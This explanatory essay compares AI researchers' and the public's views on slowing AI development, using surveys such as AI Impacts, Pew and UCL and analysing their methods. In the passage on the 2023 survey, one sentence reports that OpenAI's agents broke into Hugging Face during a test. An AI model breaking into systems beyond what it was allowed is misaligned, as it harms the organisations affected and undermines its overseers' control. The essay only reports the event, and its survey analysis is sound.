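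The mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. The median doubled largely because respondents tend to answer 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%, so it jumps to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% in 2024. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

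This round is a limited guide to opinion today. Respondents answered some 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and 21 months before Portfolio and others reported the results as part of that autumn's debate. AI Impacts also believes the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues it draws names from.

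### Who answers, and what the questions suggest to them

In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, and 1,607 of the emails failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2024 round had a lower response rate of 10%, with 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

In a reply to Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader with the username lilly argued that the 15% who responded were probably unrepresentative. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, lilly wrote, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently. If authors who wanted slower progress were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share wanting it would be about 26%, and the gap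 between researchers and the public would be wider than the published figures suggest.

The team had tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in its invitations, so that the subject would neither attract nor repel particular people. It also offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate substantially. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Grace and colleagues add that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics the team could observe, but the opinions of people who never replied remain unknown. Recipients could also still tell who had sent the invitation. AI Impacts' website carries posts with titles such as "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes", so a researcher who looks up the project before replying will see its staff's views on AI risk.

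*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much self-selection can shift the numbers. It reports the answers of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI authors. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the Harvard team also changed the wording slightly, offered bands where Grace and colleagues had asked for a number, and asked the question more than two years later. Still, the result shows why a sample of people drawn by the topic can't represent a profession.

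Other critics object to the questions themselves. They argue that asking for the probability of human extinction puts the idea in respondents' heads and invites a token figure, because 0% sounds closed-minded and 5% sounds prudent. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, responds that everyone who completed the survey estimated the chance of extinction-like outcomes in two ways, and that all four wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%.

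This reply answers only part of the objection. The four wordings drew similar answers, so it's unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result. But all four mention extinction, so comparing them can't show what people would have said if nobody had raised it. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that left the answer open, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The two findings are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about harms that seem nearly certain. In 2023, 86% of surveyed authors thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

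The answers also vary more than the medians suggest. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet respondents who were asked the narrower question gave a higher mean and twice the median. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the gap between the means is too large to put down to chance. Perhaps the narrower wording made the outcome easier to imagine by describing how it could happen. Asking people to spread 100% over five outcomes brought the mean down to 9%. The mean doubles or halves with the format of the question, which is a good reason to treat any single figure as rough.

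Grace and colleagues concede that a question's format can affect the answers. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. They doubt that AI researchers' answers would shift as much, because AI researchers are trained in quantitative work, but they haven't tested the question with those examples on AI researchers.

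Most of this dispute does not apply to the question about pace, which doesn't ask for a probability or mention catastrophe. If the risk questions did influence the answers about pace, they would presumably have made respondents more cautious, and the 35% figure for slower progress would be too high.

### October 2026: a small poll

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Nearly 40% said that development of the most advanced AI systems should slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.

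With 103 people, the margin of error on that figure is about 9.5 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 49%. Even this range assumes a random sample, which a small online poll is unlikely to achieve. The result is therefore compatible with no change since 2024 or with a rise of 15 points. The question was also narrower than AI Impacts' question. A specialist in medical imaging might want the largest general-purpose models to advance more slowly but AI as a whole to advance faster.

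A month later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may well be the same poll that found nearly 40% in favour of slowing. The two figures are consistent if more than a tenth of respondents wanted development to stop.

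As with the AI authors surveyed in 2023, more of Cybernews' respondents saw a serious danger than wanted to slow down. 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that AI that improves itself with little human help would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Most of them thought the main dangers were how people would use the technology and how it would affect society as it spread, and they might see limits on particular uses as a more direct response than a slower pace.

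### Safety specialists and laboratory staff

In 2023, conference authors in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate, 5%, for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment. Estimates varied more by where authors had studied, with a median of 10% for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% for those with degrees from Europe or North America. Authors who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Thinking about the risk may make people take it more seriously, but, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who already worry about it also have more reason to think about it.

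Specialists chosen for their knowledge of AI's effects can sound much more alarmed than a cross-section of the field. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The MIT team used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

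That 10% is not comparable to the 10% median for extinction, because the MIT panel defined catastrophe more broadly. Its definition was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so one very expensive cyberattack would qualify. The study also measured risk and did not cover the pace of development, though one of its findings might be read as a case against slowing. When the researchers modelled cost-effective precautions, all 24 risks fell and only five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. If precautions can reduce risk that much at the present speed, slowing would add less, but if they take years to put in place, the same results support slowing to allow time for them.

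People who work mainly on AI takeover and extinction became much more alarmed in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Ajeya Cotra of METR warned that AI systems produced by a cycle of self-improvement could easily overpower humanity, though she also said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Both are prominent members of a small group whose premises many researchers reject. Most of the group expects such dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Mother Jones also reports that some observers who used to be more sceptical now partly agree with the group.

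Laboratory staff are harder to study, because AI Impacts reaches too few of them and most of the other evidence comes from volunteers. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also reports.

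Palisade concedes that its 12 interviewees are not representative. It recruited them through its own contacts, people with something to say were most likely to agree, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are more useful for showing how colleagues with similar fears come to act differently. Nanda said he would resign if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Other staff spoke out in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr.

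Staff had already taken a public position on the pace of AI development in July 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures show that some employees hold this view and will put their names to it, but not how common it is. For example, 500 signatures from a workforce of 10,000 would be consistent with 5% support, if everyone who agreed saw the letter and signed it. They would also be consistent with 60% support, if most supporters never saw the letter, disliked one sentence or feared for their jobs. Nobody counts the people who read a letter and decline to sign, so it has no response rate, and its organisers can't weight the signatories to resemble their colleagues. The letter and the interviews are vivid evidence about the people closest to the technology, but they don't provide an estimate of how many of them want it slowed.

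### The chief executives

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a blog post calling for slower AI development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him, and had told his own staff that he was open to slowing the company's work. Two of the industry's most powerful figures now shared at least one conclusion with people who warned of catastrophe. According to Insider.gr, those people had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the preceding two years, when attention was mostly on AI's economic promise and risks.

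Wanting the whole industry to slow down together is a weaker position than slowing down alone. Irving told Reuters that the executives' proposals did not go far enough. He thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and that any of them could simply stop. Executives who stress coordination fear that a company that slows down alone would lose its lead to rivals without making anyone safer. In the model *r* × *H* > *C*, Irving and the executives may agree on *H* but disagree on *r* for a single company, which the executives would put near zero and Irving would put higher.

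AI Impacts can't measure this disagreement with its pace question, because it tells respondents that any change in speed affects all projects equally. A researcher who supports only a coordinated slowdown gives the same answer as one who also supports a unilateral slowdown. Altman's remark to his staff went further than agreeing with a common slowdown, because it concerned OpenAI's own pace, but he said only that he was open to a change. Two chief executives are not a representative sample of their industry, nor are 12 interviewees a representative sample of its staff.

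### Are experts still less favourable to slowing?

In 2023, conference authors were almost certainly less supportive of slowing AI than the American public. While 35% of them preferred slower progress, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and 51% of Americans supported a pause, a stronger measure, in Rethink Priorities' poll. Nonresponse is unlikely to explain the difference. About 54% of nonrespondents would have had to want slower progress for the true share among authors to reach even 51%, and the most plausible bias, which lilly describes, would make the survey overstate support for slower progress.

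By the autumn of 2026, the claim that researchers are less favourable than the public to slowing AI has become harder to support, because it depends on data from 2023 and 2024. In September, 55% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing AI would be a good thing, and 48% chose a pause in Public First's poll. The range for Cybernews' researchers, 30% to 49%, includes the second figure, and if Sandle's report concerns the same poll, a majority of them wanted development slowed or stopped. A sample of 103 is too small to establish that the gap has closed, but the safety specialists and two chief executives who have spoken out since those data were collected are at least as cautious as the public.

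Researchers and the public have differed more clearly over speeding AI up than over slowing it down. In 2023, 38% of AI authors wanted faster progress, while 8% of American voters wanted to speed AI up. In late 2024 the share of AI authors was still 34%, and in September 2026 only 8% of American adults thought AI was developing too slowly. A comparison that counts only supporters of slowing leaves out this large minority of researchers.

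## How large is the gap when both groups answer the same question?

Several research teams have asked the public and AI experts the same questions, usually about benefits, harms or regulation. One team also asked about the pace of AI development.

### Pace

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 118 AI experts and 396 registered American voters "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" Respondents could choose to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were more likely than experts to choose slowing or pausing. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

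The team's test statistic also limits how large the gap can be. A chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures how far two groups' answers depart from what one would expect if both groups held the same views. Merging the four answers into two, "slow or pause" and "maintain or accelerate", can only lower it. With χ² = 56.04, the gap in the share choosing "slow or pause" is therefore at most

½ × √(56.04 × 514 / (118 × 396)) ≈ 0.39,

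or 39 points, assuming that the team computed the statistic from unweighted answers. The gap could be a good deal smaller, for instance if many voters chose an indefinite pause where experts chose only to slow down. In the separate surveys of 2023, 35% of AI authors and 72% of American voters favoured slowing, and that 37-point difference is close to the most that the paired survey allows.

The paired survey is too small to measure the gap precisely. The team weighted the voters' responses heavily, with a design effect of 2.8, so the 396 voters give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 141. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 12 points.

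The experts had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences in the previous three years. The team emailed 8,000 of them, offering $50 for a ten-minute survey. Of these, 120 agreed to take part, a response rate of 1.5%. The team described the survey in the subject line as being about "societal-scale AI risks", which may have attracted experts who were already worried. If so, experts as a whole are less cautious than the 118 who answered, and the true gap is wider. The voters came from an opt-in panel, where the advertisement mentioned only "societal issues".

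The order of the questions may have had the opposite effect. Before the question about pace, everyone rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, from job losses to human extinction, but no benefits. That would make most people more cautious, but it probably moved voters further than experts, since people with less settled opinions are easier to sway. The question also offered no response to risk other than changing the pace, so an expert who preferred more safety research or stricter liability could not say so and might have chosen to maintain the current rate.

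Other researchers have mostly cited this study for its findings on risk. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention a comparison of American voters and AI experts that fits its description. They say it shows that both groups favour regulation and that the public considers large-scale risks more likely and more damaging, but they leave out the result on pace. Their point about regulation is also a loose reading, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks, which assumes that someone should.

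### Expected benefits

A much larger comparison by the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, a gap of 39 points. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October.

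Experts feel much more positive than the public about AI in daily life. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned. The remaining 38% in each group chose neither, so experts are no less likely than the public to have mixed feelings.

None of the main findings is about the pace of AI development. Expected benefits are still relevant to views on slowing, because people who expect more from AI will usually assign a higher value to *C*, the cost of delay.

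The public sample came from Pew's probability panel. To find experts, Pew staff listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and looked up email addresses for those in the United States. Invitees had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences covered business, policy, social science or ethics, so these experts are a broader group than the authors at technical venues whom AI Impacts surveys.

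McClain and colleagues weighted the public's answers but not the experts'. There is no census of AI experts to weight against, so they counted each expert's answer equally and warned that the results represent only the experts who responded.

### What a different mix of experts would change

Gender gives some idea of how much the missing weights could matter. Among McClain and colleagues' experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. To produce the overall figure of 56%, about 74% of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been

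0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5%.

The gap with the public would then fall from 39 points to about 32, so the surplus of men accounts for roughly a sixth of the gap.

This calculation estimates how far apart the groups would be if the experts had the public's balance of men and women. It doesn't give a better estimate of what AI experts think, because most AI experts are men. In two other surveys of AI researchers, described below, around 80% of respondents were men. With that share of men, the expert figure would be 57.6%, slightly higher than the one Pew published.

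No change in the gender mix could close the gap. If every expert in the survey had been a woman, 36% would have expected a positive effect, still 19 points above the public. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. Age, employer, field and nonresponse could each shift the result further.

### Risks and harms

A survey by University College London (UCL) suggests that the public's gloomier outlook comes mostly from lower hopes for AI rather than greater fear of it. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. Of these, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses.

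According to Tech Brew (2025), 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, 54% saw more benefits than risks, and 33% thought the two were roughly equal. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater and 57% thought the benefits were at least equal to the risks. The public was therefore 19 points more likely to see more risk than benefit. However, 15% of the public took no position, compared with about 4% of researchers. Excluding these people, the shares seeing more risk than benefit were 33% and 9%, a gap of about 24 points.

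These two surveys are less comparable than Pew's. The ONS interviewed people in Britain in 2023, while the researchers UCL surveyed answered in 2024 and worked in 92 countries. A quarter of them were in the United States and only 11% in Britain. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely. They found no substantial divergence between researchers in Britain and the others on any major issue, so the difference in country is less worrying. They had no similar check for the difference in year. If the British public became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2024, surveying both groups in 2024 would have found a larger gap.

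When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, researchers and the British public had the same top three: disinformation (chosen by 77% of researchers), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The lists first differed at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put less social interaction. But 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

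O'Donovan and colleagues call the agreement on harms a surprising convergence. The agreement is real, but it is weak evidence that the groups agree about slowing, because two people can rank harms identically even if one thinks all of them serious and the other thinks all of them minor. When the researchers surveyed were asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 1.6% gave answers about the speed of development, and 1.0% worried that progress might stall. More of them might still support slowing, since someone whose main worry is disinformation could favour it as a remedy.

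To say whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, people have to combine two judgements, which Bao (2022) measured separately in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. In March and April 2022, she surveyed scientists at American institutions who had published AI-related papers between 2010 and 2020, and 2,352 of them (about 8%) responded. The scientists and a sample of the public perceived similar levels of risk, but the scientists expected more benefit.

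Bao later published the comparison with two colleagues, dividing each group into five types. O’Donovan and colleagues give the shares:

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were more often positive than the public, as in the other surveys, but they were also twice as likely to be ambivalent. If the sceptics are people who see high risk and little benefit, about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risk, while 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefit. On these figures, the disagreement between the groups was almost entirely about AI's benefits rather than its dangers.

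Ambivalent scientists' views on slowing are also the hardest to guess. They might want to slow down because the risks are high, or continue because the benefits are high. A comparison of expected benefits would count them as optimists, which could overstate opposition to slowing.

Bao's survey predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and later results make the agreement on risk look less general. In October 2023, the voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated the 18 harms as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The two groups still ranked the harms similarly, and both rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but worse if they happened. Their ratings differed more on damage than on likelihood.

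McClain and colleagues found in 2024 that the size of the gap depended on the harm. Similar shares of experts and the public were highly concerned about faults in what AI systems produce, such as inaccurate information (70% and 66%) and biased decisions (55% of each). The gap was wider for things people may lose to AI, with the public 20 points more likely to be highly concerned about loss of human connection and 31 points more likely to be highly concerned about job losses.

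Other comparisons also find that experts are more hopeful than the public but share some of its worries. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a survey in which technical experts were generally more optimistic than ordinary citizens and gave more weight to benefits than to hazards. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, asked similar questions of a representative sample of American adults and what it calls a non-scientific sample of experts. Both groups ranked privacy first among the areas where they expected AI to do harm by 2040.

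### Regulation and other limits

The gap nearly disappears on government regulation. McClain and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans and 56% of experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Similar shares, 55% of the public and 57% of experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The public was somewhat more likely than experts to have low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively (62% versus 53%).

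This agreement is weak evidence about how fast either group wants AI to develop, since many rules wouldn't slow development. Pew's question also measures whether people fear too little regulation, but not how much more they want. A person who wants one more privacy law and a person who wants a licence for every large model would both give the same answer.

The gap reopens when the question describes a particular restriction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The questions concerned AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, compared with 17%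 and 59% of researchers.

The public was also significantly more supportive than researchers of the government discouraging, regulating or banning the development of such systems. Two-thirds of the public (66%) wanted immediate regulation, while researchers were split, with 41% in favor and 40% opposed. On an outright ban, 31% of the public agreed and 41% disagreed, while 66% of researchers disagreed. Each respondent saw only half of the 14 statements, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7 or 8 points. The gaps of 24 points on never building such systems and 25 points on regulating them now are much larger than that.

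Dreksler and colleagues' questions are among the few about restraint that both researchers and the public answered, but they concern AI that could have feelings, not AI in general. People may oppose creating a machine that can suffer, or one that might claim rights, and still be happy for ordinary AI to advance quickly. Others may want all AI slowed to protect jobs and have no opinion about machine feelings. Most respondents also doubted that such systems existed. The median researcher put the chance at 1% and the median member of the public at 5%, so a promise never to build them would have seemed to mean giving up little at the time.

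The study does rule out some simple reasons for the difference. The two groups' forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience did not differ significantly, so expecting such systems sooner doesn't explain the public's greater caution. Nor did the public think it had less to lose by forgoing them, since most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers disagreed for every task on the list. In their view, people could forgo such systems and still get the capabilities, but researchers were much less willing than the public to rule them out.

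On training data, the size of the gap between researchers and the public depends on whether undecided respondents are counted. In the UCL survey, 47% of researchers in universities and 43% in industry said companies should train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. In a 2023 British poll, 37% of the public said so, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without the undecided, the figure is 49% for the public and between 45% and 49% for researchers, which leaves practically no gap.

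Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a 26-point gap on a similar question, with 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposing training on copyrighted material without consent. Their question had no compromise option such as letting creators opt out, which the researchers in UCL's survey could choose, but the sample is more likely to have distorted the result. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged people to pass the survey on. After filtering, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. This is a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, so there is no basis for generalizing its results to a wider population. Loakman and Lin object that Pew's use of a standing panel creates a substantial response bias, but Pew at least knows how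 people entered its panel and can weight their answers accordingly.

### Which gap is largest?

| Question | Study | Public | AI experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 17% | 56% | 39 points |
| More excited than concerned about AI | McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 11% | 47% | 36 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | 28% | 9% | 19 points |
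| Highly concerned about job losses | McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 56% | 25% | 31 points |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Regulation more likely to be too weak than too strict | McClain and colleagues, 2024 | about 60% | 56% | about 4 points |
| Regulate AI with subjective experience now | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 66% | 41% | 25 points |
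| Never build AI with subjective experience | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 41% | 17% | 24 points |
| Slow or pause AI progress | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023 | Higher | Lower | At most 39 points |

The best-established gap between experts and the public is in how much benefit they expect from AI. It appears in American and British data, in surveys that recruited experts in different ways, and in surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Its size depends on the question, but no plausible correction for the mix of respondents would remove it.

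A gap in support for slowing also existed in October 2023, although its size is uncertain. The evidence is thinner because it comes from one small survey, but that year's unpaired polls point the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found this disagreement a year before Pew's figures on regulation, so those figures alone don't show that experts and the public agree on how to handle AI.

That disagreement may have narrowed, because the question on pace was asked almost three years before the industry's calls for a slowdown in 2026. Researchers could find out by offering both groups the same four options again, preferably with several hundred experts and without first presenting the 18 harms.

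## Is the public mistaken about the facts?

Most people know little about how AI works. They encounter it through chatbots, news reports and films, and many have no settled view of it. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by McClain and colleagues, a third of American adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. People who are unsure have to judge the danger from the examples they remember, which tend to be disasters. On this account, they overestimate *r*, the amount by which slowing AI development would reduce the probability of catastrophe. If they knew what researchers know, they would expect less benefit from delay, and much of the gap would disappear.

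Most people would agree that the public knows little about AI. It is harder to show that this ignorance makes people cautious, because it could just as easily make them too relaxed.

In the UCL survey, 5.4% of AI researchers named public misunderstanding as their biggest worry about AI, slightly more than named bias (4.5%) or privacy (4.0%). One respondent complained that people don't realize current AI is a set of statistical methods and not intelligent. Someone who overrates AI in this way might fear it more, but might also trust it too much.

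O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran that survey, doubt that ignorance explains much. They say that scientists and policymakers have often blamed ignorance for public mistrust of new technologies, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. The evidence on a new technology's risks is usually uncertain, so there may be few settled facts for the public to get wrong. This objection is weaker for everyday matters than for catastrophes, since a person can be plainly wrong about how a chatbot produces its answers.

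### How people judge risk

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from various causes. People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and strokes. The researchers attributed the pattern partly to availability, the tendency to think an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A death in a tornado is much more likely to make the news than a death from a stroke.

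Slovic and his colleagues described biases in experts as well as in lay people. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics associated with how people judge risk, so expertise may not have caused the differences in judgment. Pew's comparison has the same problem, because so many of its experts were men.

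Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one study before theirs had checked anyone's answers against the truth. In that study, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1985, 15 experts from mixed backgrounds estimated annual numbers of deaths more accurately than groups of lay people did, but 15 people are a small basis for a general rule. Rowe and Wright's conclusion is also limited, because a lack of good evidence that experts are more accurate doesn't show that they are no better than anyone else.

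All of this research relies on comparing people's estimates with death statistics, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe. The work on availability therefore shows how the public could be mistaken about AI, but not that it is. People may also call a hazard risky because they dread it or never agreed to be exposed to it, and neither reason involves a mistake about the number of deaths.

Public caution about AI doesn't seem to come mainly from films about rogue machines, because extinction isn't the risk that moves people most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting net harm than with expecting extinction.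 The availability heuristic could still play a part, since a story about a neighbour who lost a job is also vivid.

People's estimates of extinction risk are better evidence that the public is mistaken. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median for the population was 15% and the mean 26%. That autumn, the median among researchers who had published on AI was 5%, and their question was broader because it also covered permanent disempowerment. If the researchers are right, the typical member of the public overestimates the risk of extinction at least threefold.

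However, the most common answer among the public was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who give a percentage may not understand what it implies. When the group used a verbal scale two months earlier, only 22% of adults said extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. Many respondents may have had no firm belief about the risk.

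Expert opinion is not a reliable standard either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A member of the public who says 15% is well within that range. Showing that 15% is mistaken would require an argument about AI itself, because averaging the opinions of such divided experts can't settle the question.

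Some public mistakes also lead people to worry too little. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed, and then asked people in a new sample why they disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that most of the common reasons were about timing and priorities, for example that other threats were more urgent. But about 9% of the explanations were that AI would stay under human control, and 5% were that it couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. A computer virus can do damage without being sentient, so people who relied on that reason would have grounds to worry more if they learned about the subject.

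### Estimating what an informed public would want

Political scientists use the term enlightened preferences for what people would favour if they knew more but were otherwise the same. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* cites a demanding version by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in which people have perfect information and have lived through the consequences of each choice before making it. Researchers can't give survey respondents that hindsight, so they estimate what people would think if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them.

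The economist Bryan Caplan outlined the method in a 2008 blog post, *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. A researcher first gives a sample of people a test of factual knowledge, which in a political survey might ask how many senators each state has. The same people then answer questions about policy and report their income, gender, race, party and so on. Next, the researcher fits a regression, which estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike:

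S = a + b × K + c × D

To estimate what a fully informed public would want, the researcher models the probability that a person supports slowing AI development, based on their demographic characteristics and their knowledge, scored from 0 to 1. The model estimates the difference in support between the best-informed and least-informed people with the same demographic characteristics. The researcher then predicts every respondent's answer with their knowledge score set to 1 and their demographic characteristics unchanged, and averages the predictions.

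In an invented example, 64% of the public and 35% of experts favour slowing. To keep the arithmetic simple, people either pass or fail the knowledge test, and passing is unrelated to demographics. Of the 40% who pass, 55% favour slowing. Of the 60% who fail, 70% do. Together they give

0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 70 = 64%.

If everyone passed, the model would predict 55%. Knowledge would then account for 9 points of the 29-point gap between the public and the experts, or just under a third. The other 20 points could come from different aims, distrust, a different judgement of the risk, or knowledge that the test didn't cover.

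Althaus found that Americans who know more about politics want systematically different policies, even after he controlled for many other characteristics. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan calls the evidence massive but reports that Robert Erikson, another leading political scientist, was not convinced.

With AI, one reason for doubt is that people choose whether to learn about the subject. Suppose that half the public are technology enthusiasts, of whom 44% favour slowing, and that 84% of everyone else does. Enthusiasts read more about AI, so 58% of them pass the test, compared with 22% of the others. Suppose also that learning about AI never changes anybody's mind. Enthusiasts then make up 72.5% of the people who pass, and support for slowing among those who pass is

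0.725 × 44 + 0.275 × 84 = 55%.

Among those who fail, it is 70%. These are the same figures as before, so the method would again attribute 9 points to knowledge, although the true effect is zero. Controlling for income, gender and party wouldn't help, because none of these measures enthusiasm.

The problem is worse in comparisons with experts, because they liked the subject enough to make a career of it. But some people study AI because it frightens them, and if enough people did, the method would make knowledge appear to increase support for slowing AI development.

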